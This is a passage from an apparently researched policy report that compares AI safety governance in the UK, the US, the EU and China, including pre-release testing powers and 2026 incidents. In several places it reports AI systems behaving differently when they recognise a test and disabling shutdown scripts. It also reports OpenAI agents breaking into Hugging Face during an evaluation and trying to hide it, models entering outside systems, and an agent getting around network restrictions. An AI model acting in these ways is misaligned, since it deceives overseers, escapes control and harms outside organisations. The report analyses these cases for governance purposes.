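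TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable. The CAC's own tests may share this weakness, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass them. In its preface, TC260 adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself and warns that people may fail to foresee or control the results. AISI's directors raised a similar concern with Andy Burnham in November.

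The framework also has three appendices. The first explains how to grade risks. The second, on agents, is the longest, at nine pages in the Chinese text. Its advice, which OhmyNews compares to the way a company manages its staff, is that an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is taken out of use. The third covers trustworthy AI in two pages and, according to OhmyNews, includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to take sides. These are claims that states make against each other, and they do not help a person whom an AI system has treated badly.

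None of this is law. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, Wen called the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar function, but it explains duties that the AI Act already imposes. Most of TC260's advice on loss of control doesn't correspond to any such duty, so a company that ignores it risks official displeasure more than a specific penalty.

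### What has become binding

China has started to turn some of this advice into rules, but the legal force of the new texts varies. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets the new clause as a policy signal because it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The clause still gives later AI rules a firmer basis in statute.

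On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a separate subject of regulation. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper actions, and users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. CNA describes these as requirements, but lawyers writing for Mondaq call the text a policy document. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because the bodies that issued it also write binding rules.

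The rules on human-like companion services have been binding on providers since 15 July 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the CAC softened several requirements after the draft but strengthened the protection of children. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. The CAC is guarding against emotional dependence and manipulation, which the frontier laws in the US mostly do not address.

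China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that it would be the world's first of its kind. Some of the pressure came from the rapid spread in China of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* predicted that this would speed up standards work already under way. A mandatory standard would matter more than the framework because a company could break the law by ignoring it. Until the text is final, nobody can tell whether it will cover deceptive models or mostly permissions and passwords.

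On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a voluntary pact on AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They promised to monitor their agents and to build in cut-off mechanisms for abnormal behaviour.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the healthy development of AI. Concordia AI thinks the government has not given up on a general law but wants to take its time over a wider set of laws. In August 2026, a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. Research is an early stage of lawmaking, though scholars have already written three competing model laws. A general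 law could fill gaps left by rules for individual services, but it would reduce the flexibility that Chinese officials value.

### China abroad

President Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and he asked the authorities to watch both its inherent and its derivative risks, The Straits Times reported. TC260 uses the same terms, which suggests that the committee's work is not purely technical.

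China wants the United Nations to lead global AI governance. It is also promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the CAC would run the system at home and the new organisation would represent China and its allies abroad. Framework 3.0 describes the organisation as an authoritative and open platform.

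Chinese officials and state media are much less friendly to safety proposals from American companies. When Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, a China Daily editorial dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and on 14 September Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA. A day later he sounded more conciliatory and said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control.

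China's suspicion is plausible because a slowdown agreed among American companies could preserve their lead. But a self-interested proposal may still address a real danger. China's own minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure.

The two governments agreed on a way to talk soon afterwards. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). They planned another exchange by November. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, such a channel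 could help Beijing find out quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Nothing in these reports suggests that either government offered to let the other inspect its laboratories, which would be a much larger commitment than sharing news of an incident.

### Is censorship being counted as safety?

The most serious objection to China's claim to rank safety high is that much of what it calls safety is censorship. The filing test supports this, since a chatbot that freely discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests will fail the CAC's checks even though such discussion injures nobody. Counting every Chinese security requirement as a safety measure would therefore overstate how much the state does about dangerous models.

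Tse replied in his CNA interview that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. In 2024, *AI Safety in China #17*, from his group Concordia AI, had already reported that the first framework covered frontier risks substantially. Concordia AI works partly from Beijing and has reason to keep good relations with officials there, but researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, came to a similar view. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

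The content of the documents also supports Tse, because a desire to silence critics would not by itself explain why they cover risks unrelated to political speech. They include a passage on models that disable their own shutdown scripts. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, lists "alignment resistance" among its frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

These replies show that the concern about frontier risks is sincere, but not that it has the same legal force as censorship. A provider must meet a numerical pass mark on forbidden content before launching, while the advice on deceptive models remains voluntary. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The mandatory standard on agents could narrow the gap in legal force.

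The CAC could also use the filing system for frontier safety, because it already examines services before launch and can keep them off the market. But staff skilled at spotting forbidden sentences may not be able to find a model's hidden dangerous abilities. Outsiders would also struggle to judge their work, because the CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed filing but not their security assessments. If a model is missing from the list, the public cannot tell whether the CAC found it dangerous or politically unreliable, or whether the provider was late with the paperwork.

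## What comparisons of the official texts show

The EU has a reputation for protecting rights, the US for promoting innovation, China for keeping control and the UK for staying flexible. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compared all four using laws, policy papers, case studies and interviews, and reached much the same conclusions. The comparison is qualitative, and a reader who expects the EU to care about rights will find plenty of passages that confirm it, so it is hard to tell how far these reputations influenced the findings.

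Other researchers have tried to guard against this by sorting the contents of official texts into fixed categories and comparing the results. Their findings support some parts of the reputations and contradict others.

### The same words with different contents

In 2023 Probasco and Curlee, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared national guidance from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and Japan. They found six recurring terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. They broke these into 18 narrower elements and recorded which countries' texts contained each.

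The British and American texts agree that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and that discrimination is unfair. The British guidance also gives affected people a role in holding the system to account, and says people should be able to discuss a decision with "a competent human being". The American texts promise affected users an explanation but give them no such role. Only the American texts mention intellectual property in connection with privacy.

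In the CSET table, the British texts contain 14 of the 18 elements and the American texts nine. The British texts are detailed manuals from the Information Commissioner's Office on complying with data protection law, while the American ones are a 2020 presidential order and guidance from the White House budget office. A manual has room for many more elements than an order, so the counts are not evidence that the UK takes these values more seriously. Probasco and Curlee acknowledge the mismatch between the types of document.

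The two researchers found that only the US and Australia list safety as a separate term. The UK is missing because the British documents they selected did not include the White Paper, in which the government had put safety first seven months earlier.

### Shares of the rules

Fritz and Giardini, who found the largest share of fairness rules in China, work for Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation. They tagged every provision in 11 rulebooks using a list of more than 70 regulatory requirements, and assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five principles. The rulebooks came from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the US, so the results do not cover the UK.

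Accountability made up over 40 percent of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and over 30 percent of those in the American texts. Safety made up roughly 20 percent everywhere, which is surprising given the EU's reputation for caution and the US's for a relaxed approach. Inclusive growth was the smallest category overall, and its share was largest in the US, at slightly over 10 percent.

China's lead on fairness is the result that least fits its reputation. This may be partly because the OECD groups fairness with privacy, so a duty to protect personal data could raise a country's fairness score without addressing discrimination.

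Official texts that devote equal shares to a principle can also impose different duties. Fritz and Giardini point out that, to make AI more transparent, some governments give people a right to information, others require public disclosure and others want watermarks on AI-generated content.

### How a score is made

In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) counted how often texts from the EU, the US, China and the IEEE (an engineers' association that writes technical standards) mention each ethical principle. The dissertation shows how such scores are calculated and how easily they mislead.

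A coder marks every passage that mentions a principle, and each principle's score is its share of all the marks. The AI Act and the EU's ethics guidelines together received 562 marks, 98 of them for accountability, so the EU's score for accountability is 17.4 percent.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of all principles | 562 | 440 | 474 |
| Mentions of accountability | 98 | 93 | No category |
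| Accountability, published share | 17.4% | 22.7% | – |
| Accountability, recalculated share | 17.4% | 21.1% | – |
| Mentions of fairness | 86 | 52 | No category |
| Fairness, published share | 15.3% | 12.7% | – |
| Fairness, recalculated share | 15.3% | 11.8% | – |

The recalculated shares correct an error, since the published percentages for the US and China each add up to about 107.

In the texts Du chose, accountability was the most frequent principle on the American side and transparency on the European side, and fairness had a somewhat larger share in the EU. These figures do not show that the US values accountability more than the EU does, because accountability appears more often in the EU texts, 98 times against 93, and its share depends on which other categories are in the list. The American list has a category for innovation and competitiveness that the European one lacks, while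 the European list has one for sustainability. If we keep only the six categories that both lists contain, the gap in accountability's share grows from 3.7 percentage points to almost 7.

China has no score for either value. Du planned to code every jurisdiction for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and human oversight, but only privacy appears in the Chinese list. The largest Chinese categories are national strategic development (112 mentions), technological sovereignty (98) and "security and controllability" (86). A value without a category may still appear in the texts. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Du notes that Chinese texts mention fairness in connection with avoiding discrimination.

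The dissertation is weak evidence about governments for other reasons too. Its method chapter describes a planned test of whether different coders would mark the same passages, but no result is reported with these tables. One section ends with the words "Let me know if you need adjustments", which suggests that a chatbot wrote part of the text.

Fritz and Giardini of Digital Policy Alert found a larger share for accountability in the EU than in the US, while Du found the opposite. Both can be right about their own samples. Statutes contain many duties to keep records and submit to inspection, and a researcher who codes requirements counts these as accountability whether or not the word appears. Du's American sample included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper with no legal force. Probasco and Curlee left that paper out because it did not represent the official American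 position.

### Where American and Chinese texts overlap

Shares cannot show whether two governments mean the same thing by a word. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closer. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and extracted 430 passages, tagging each with the risk or governance method it concerned. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries' passages on a subject agreed, and settled their differences by discussion.

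| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

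The two countries therefore agree more about the risks than about how to address them. Liability, meaning who pays when a system causes harm, is among the subjects where they overlap least.

A word count would miss some of the differences between the American and Chinese approaches, as the passages on chemical weapons show. Biden's executive order focused on how much AI would add to someone's ability to build such a weapon. CAICT, the Chinese think tank, tests what models write about hazardous chemicals and classifies the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

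The grades still involve a good deal of judgement. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure agreement between coders, and they were looking for subjects the two governments could discuss, which may have made their grading generous. Their sample is also unbalanced. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, and two were draft laws written by scholars that the state has not adopted. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive, many of them from Biden's order. The researchers left out state laws.

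### Duties in three particular cases

Another method is to imagine a particular AI system and ask which binding duties would apply to it. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) did this in August 2026 for the EU, the US and China. ("FAIR" is a standard for managing data, unrelated to fairness.) The paper considered three systems: a robotic arm that reads a patient's brain signals, software that collects debts through a central bank's digital currency, and a program that shares out scarce computing time among researchers. For each one, it recorded what brings the system under the rules, what its operator must do, who enforces this and how well the paperwork would support an audit.

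The comparison tables list binding duties on bias for the maker of the robotic arm in the EU and China, but only voluntary guidance on fairness in the US. In the debt collector's case, American borrowers have a statutory right to dispute a debt and protection under credit discrimination law, although regulators mostly act after harm has occurred. The EU would require bias checks beforehand if the system counted as high-risk, and China requires bias to be prevented throughout the system's life. All three jurisdictions have a gap where the program that allocates computing time is concerned, even though it could decide whose research goes ahead.

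Sharma and colleagues found two problems across the EU, China and the US. The rules require fairness or an explanation without specifying how to measure it. Enforcement also follows different timetables. The EU requires evidence before a product goes on sale, China combines registration with official control, and the US relies on regulators who step in later. A company that sells in all three needs a different set of evidence for each.

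Their review rates enforcement as strong in the EU and China and moderate in the US. The China rating depends on secondary sources, and the EU rating was partly out of date when the review was published. The researchers expected the AI Act to apply in full from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus had just postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For now, the maker of the robotic arm must follow medical device and data protection law, but not the AI Act's rules on bias.

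It is also impossible to tell from a law's text alone how much it will cover. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk under the EU's scheme, but could not tell which class applied to the other 40 percent.

### Translation and age

The double meaning of *anquan* is a particular problem for these studies because a coder working in English has to choose between safety and security, and two coders could reasonably treat the same sentence differently. Du used only sources available in English. Siddiqui and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reading the Chinese originals, so their results on China deserve more trust.

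Age is a greater problem, because most of the samples end in 2024 or earlier. Since then, changes in the wording of official texts and changes in legal force have often gone separate ways:

- In the US, Trump revoked the Biden order on which much of the American evidence rests. In a word count, his June 2026 order would score zero on most of the values, yet the state frontier laws impose duties on several of them.
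- In the EU, a count of the AI Act's provisions would have changed little since 2024 and would not reveal that the Omnibus had postponed many of them.
- In China, a count of the latest safety framework would show much more attention to loss of control, although the framework is still voluntary.

### Which differences hold up

The most robust difference is that the EU and China write binding duties that apply before harm occurs, while the US federal government prefers guidance and acts afterwards under older laws. Sharma and colleagues found this by examining duties, and Al-Maamari found it by qualitative comparison. Du's word counts are doubtful but show the same difference. Binding legislation makes up 36 percent of the references to regulatory methods in the EU texts and 38 percent in the Chinese ones, but only 14 percent in the American ones. The US finding applies only to the federal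 government, since these samples mostly leave out the states.

Evidence from more than one method also shows that China tends to tie AI rules to the aims of the state. The dissertation's categories reflect this, but the more reliable evidence is that Chinese testers treat dangerous knowledge as a kind of forbidden content.

The evidence for ranking individual values is much weaker. In the one study that measured it, the share of rules devoted to safety was about the same everywhere. Whether the EU or the US ranks higher on accountability depends on the study. China ranks first on fairness in one count and has no fairness score in another, so neither result reliably shows whether China cares more or less about discrimination than the others.

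None of the studies with figures for the EU, the US or China covers the UK. The evidence that British guidance offers individuals more explanation comes from a single comparison, in which the British documents were by far the most detailed. Only a comparison of legal rights can show whether someone in Britain can get a better explanation than someone in California or Shanghai.

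## Safety: what must be prevented, and whether the state needs power to stop a model

Safety takes up about the same share of the rules in the EU, the US and China. But the UK, the US, the EU and China differ in what they are trying to prevent and in whether any official could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The incidents of 2026 tested whether officials could do so.

### What each government counts as a safety failure

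The UK government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library). Taken literally, this would cover almost anything that goes wrong with AI. AISI works from a much shorter list of risks: weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control.

The EU covers safety under two sets of rules. Its frontier duties deal with large-scale risks, while its high-risk rules treat a faulty medical device or a biased credit score as a defective product. Since 2025, the US federal government has mostly treated safety as security against attackers and foreign rivals. US state laws on frontier models concentrate on catastrophes and leave ordinary product defects to older law. Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for all these things and for political stability.

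All four governments worry that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for both. All four also worry about loss of control, but only the EU has made assessing that risk a general legal duty for frontier developers. Outlook India reports that, according to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, China's principle of preventing loss of control is meant to guard against threats to human survival.

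China differs from the other three on political stability, because it requires chatbots to pass a test on forbidden content before launch. The nearest category in the EU's frontier rules is harmful manipulation, which covers AI that deceives or pressures people, not AI that criticises a government.

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models because foreigners could use them, adding a kind of safety failure that depends on who is using the model. China's standards committee, TC260, lists other countries' export controls among the risks of AI, so Beijing can regard Washington's safety measures as safety failures. Some American allies were uneasy too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch". The UK's Cabinet Office later ordered an urgent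 assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

### Who can stop a model

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the rules | Access before release | Independent verification | Power to delay, restrict or withdraw |
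|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No threshold in law | By agreement with AISI | AISI's tests, if the developer consents | None aimed at models; regulators can act against harmful uses |
| United States (federal) | Classified test of hacking ability | By agreement, for up to 30 days | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord | None written for AI; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
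| United States (California) | 10²⁶ FLOP | None; the developer publishes reports | Not required | None over a release |
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Report to the AI Office, under the Code of Practice | The Commission can test the model itself | The Commission can restrict access to the EU market |
| China | A public service that could sway opinion | Filing with the CAC before launch | Officials review the company's tests and can run their own | The CAC can hold up the filing or order the service offline |

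The US and UK entries could change soon. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. British ministers can already make regulations on AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but according to Rough they had not done so by mid-October.

### An open-weight model above both thresholds

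Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the EU's threshold and three times California's, and plans to publish the weights next month. The developer's own tests suggest that the model could help a moderately skilled criminal attack a water company.

In the UK, the amount of compute has no legal effect, and nobody could order the developer to delay release. The developer may offer the model to AISI, which could explain the danger to the company and to ministers. The government could also warn British businesses, as it did before Anthropic released its Mythos model.

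In the US, the developer may ask the National Security Agency whether the model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government up to 30 days of access and still publish it afterwards. If the developer earns more than $500 million a year, California requires it to publish a safety framework, follow that framework and publish a report on the model. Releasing the model would therefore break the law if the developer's framework promised never to release a model with this ability, but might not if the promise was weaker.

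The EU's frontier duties would apply even though the model's weights are open, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the danger. If the developer had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it would also send the AI Office a report before release. But it would not need the office's approval, so it could still release the model on schedule and risk a fine or a restriction afterwards.

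China's rules depend on the service offered, not on compute. Publishing weights alone is not offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, so the developer would apparently have nothing to file. If it also launched a public chatbot built on the model, it would first have to satisfy the CAC, whose test might detect forbidden answers but miss the model's ability to attack a water company.

Once a model's weights are published, an order to withdraw it can remove it from a European website but not from a laptop in another country. A power to withdraw is therefore much less useful for such a model than for one that runs only on its developer's servers. To be sure of preventing harm, an official would have to act before publication, and none of the four jurisdictions requires an official's consent at that point.

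Such a requirement would also have a drawback, because blocking the release of weights can take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Outlook India reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

### The case for voluntary testing and the case for legal power

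British ministers argue that good relations with developers make testing possible. In February 2025 the government told MPs that working with the leading companies let it run scientific tests of new abilities, and promised to test models from any country, open or closed (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI gets early access because developers respect it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

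Voluntary testing can also be quick, because AISI's staff can start while engineers are still changing the model, without serving a notice or waiting for an appeal. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" may suit the technology badly, according to UK Parliament records. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more moderate, recommending that if Parliament starts with a narrow bill on frontier AI, the bill should build regulators' capacity and improve scientific understanding of the risks. An official who could stop a model but had no means of judging it might block harmless products and approve dangerous ones.

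The argument for legal power is that without it a developer can refuse to be tested or ignore the results. Suppose AISI concludes that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, but the company considers the risk acceptable because its filters stop most such requests. Without a law, the company decides, although the public bears much of the risk. SCL reports that the business committee would also require a new assessment whenever a high-risk system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially, because a test before release is weak evidence about a model that its developer has since altered.

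Parts of the industry accept this argument. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that include testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. Few people now object to testing. The disagreement is over who should decide when testers and the developer reach different conclusions, and whether developers would hide more from testers whose findings could stop a release.

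### June: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026. A smaller group received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

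A member of the House of Lords claimed on 16 June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could reveal instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Westminster Brief records that the minister confirmed AISI had tested both models but did not address what it had found. If the claim is right, this is the kind of case that worries people who want the state to have legal power to stop a model. It would not prove that Anthropic was reckless, because the company argues that no developer can yet block every attempt to get around safeguards and that it relied on monitoring to catch the rest.

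By then the US government had intervened. Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and the company says they never told it why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

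On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan.

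The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and that a bill in Congress would give the department the authority it seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order.

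A company lost its product within hours even though it had let the government test the model, and the government did not need an AI statute to make this happen. Other developers evidently noticed, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

It remains unclear whether the danger justified the order. Mondaq cites reports that researchers had found a way to reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier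 AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports.

A proper statute might have led to a narrower order, or at least to written reasons that outsiders could check. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But if the danger was real, such a process might have left the model online longer. The episode is good evidence that a government will stop a model when it is alarmed enough, even if the legislature has written no rules for doing so.

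### July: the attack on Hugging Face

Rough describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation and tried to conceal it. Giving a regulator the right to test models before release, or to block their release, would probably not have prevented the attack, because it began during the company's own tests. The regulator would have needed authority over how OpenAI contains its experiments, which is why the business committee wants safeguards to apply during development.

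Mandatory incident reporting might not have brought the facts out much sooner either. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A duty to report within 24 hours does little while the company doesn't know it has anything to report. A duty to monitor experiments closely would have been more useful.

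Anthropic and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests, and in August Meta disclosed that a security firm's misconfigured test had let a Meta model exploit a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Three large companies have failed to contain their tests, so one careless laboratory cannot explain the problem. State testers face the same hazard, because AISI has given a model internet access and switched off the developer's protections to measure the most it can do. If Parliament gives AISI more models to test, it will also have to make sure that AISI can contain them.

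The British government responded by announcing a team to deal with incidents caused by AI agents. The team may limit the damage from the next attack, but it does not make developers run their experiments more carefully.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the limits of a British power

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. According to a Financial Times report summarised in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let AISI test the model before launch, although it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

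Anthropic's case is the clearest evidence that a developer can refuse a UK safety review. MPs had wanted the government to name companies that refuse, but in this case the press did so. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) was among the articles reporting the refusal on 9 September. Sixteen days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, so bad publicity had evidently not resolved the issue.

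It is much less certain that a law would have helped. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI, but nobody has confirmed this and Anthropic declined to comment. If the suspicion was correct, a British right of access would have forced Anthropic to choose between two governments, and an American company would probably obey its own. Britain's usual threat, a ban on sales, would also have been weak, because Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations.

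The Mythos 5.1 case shows that AISI's access can depend on relations between governments, which British law alone cannot control. A statutory right of access would be more useful against a developer that wants British customers but refuses access for commercial reasons.

### Pauses that the laboratories chose

The best evidence for self-restraint came from the same companies. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press. Days later Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI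 had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions cost money and no regulator ordered them, which suggests that companies will sometimes put safety ahead of a release. But the training pauses followed harm or a near miss, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around network restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

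A regulator with legal powers could have set conditions for restarting and asked an outsider to check them. This would have prevented the September incident only if the outsider had spotted a weakness that OpenAI's engineers missed, and nothing published so far shows whether an outsider would have. The pauses also don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead to a rival that carried on.

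### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be a record of how developers have responded to official testers. For each model, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, could record how long they had to test it, whether they advised against release and what the company did next. They could publish the totals without revealing dangerous details. If companies had nearly always fixed the problem or delayed the release, voluntary testing would look adequate. Even two or three releases against clear advice would be a strong argument for giving the state power to block releases, because one bad release could do great harm.

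If the companies that work with AISI voluntarily keep selling their best models in the EU and answer the AI Office fully, there will be much less reason to fear that compulsion drives developers away. If they delay European releases, or tell AISI more than they tell the AI Office, British ministers will have good evidence for leaving testing voluntary.

Counting incidents could show whether legal powers make laboratories safer, but only if every developer has to report the same kinds of event. At present, a company that discloses many incidents may be more careless than its rivals or simply more honest. The US government already has the evidence missing from the two disputes with Anthropic. The Commerce Department could publish its technical grounds for the June order, and the government could disclose whether it asked Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

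## Explanation and challenge: what an affected person can demand

In June 2026 Anthropic complained that US officials had asked it to pause a release without telling it why. People whose loan applications are rejected by software often have the same complaint, but they don't have a company's lawyers to pursue it. How much explanation the law entitles them to depends partly on whom lawmakers think explanations are for.

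### Three audiences for one refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan. The lender's software, built on a frontier model, reads her application and bank statements and turns her down without any employee looking at the file. It rejects her because the model counted a debt she had repaid in March as outstanding.

A report on a refused loan can satisfy the applicant, the engineer or the regulator and be useless to the other two. The applicant needs to know that she was refused because of the debt, since she can prove that she repaid it. The engineer who maintains the software needs to know why the model misread the statement, which would mean little to the applicant. The regulator needs to know how many other people the software has refused for the same reason, and whether the lender noticed.

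Consumer groups put the affected person first. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European federation BEUC calls for companies that use high-risk AI to explain their decisions without being asked, and for a way to complain when they do not.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act addresses more than one audience. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it clear enough for the company using it to interpret the results. Article 86 covers explanations to the person affected. A lender that gets poor information from its supplier under Article 13 will have little to tell a borrower under Article 86. If the software runs on a frontier model, the supplier depends on the model's developer, who may not know why the model gave a particular answer.

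*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, objects that explainable AI concentrates on the algorithm and ignores the social setting of the decision. It argues instead for AI whose decisions can be justified. A lender might justify a refusal by showing that its facts were correct and its criteria lawful and relevant. It would not need to know what happened inside the model. In this case the lender could not justify the refusal, because the fact was wrong.

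### What she can demand

The table shows her position in early December 2026, assuming that the software alone refused her.

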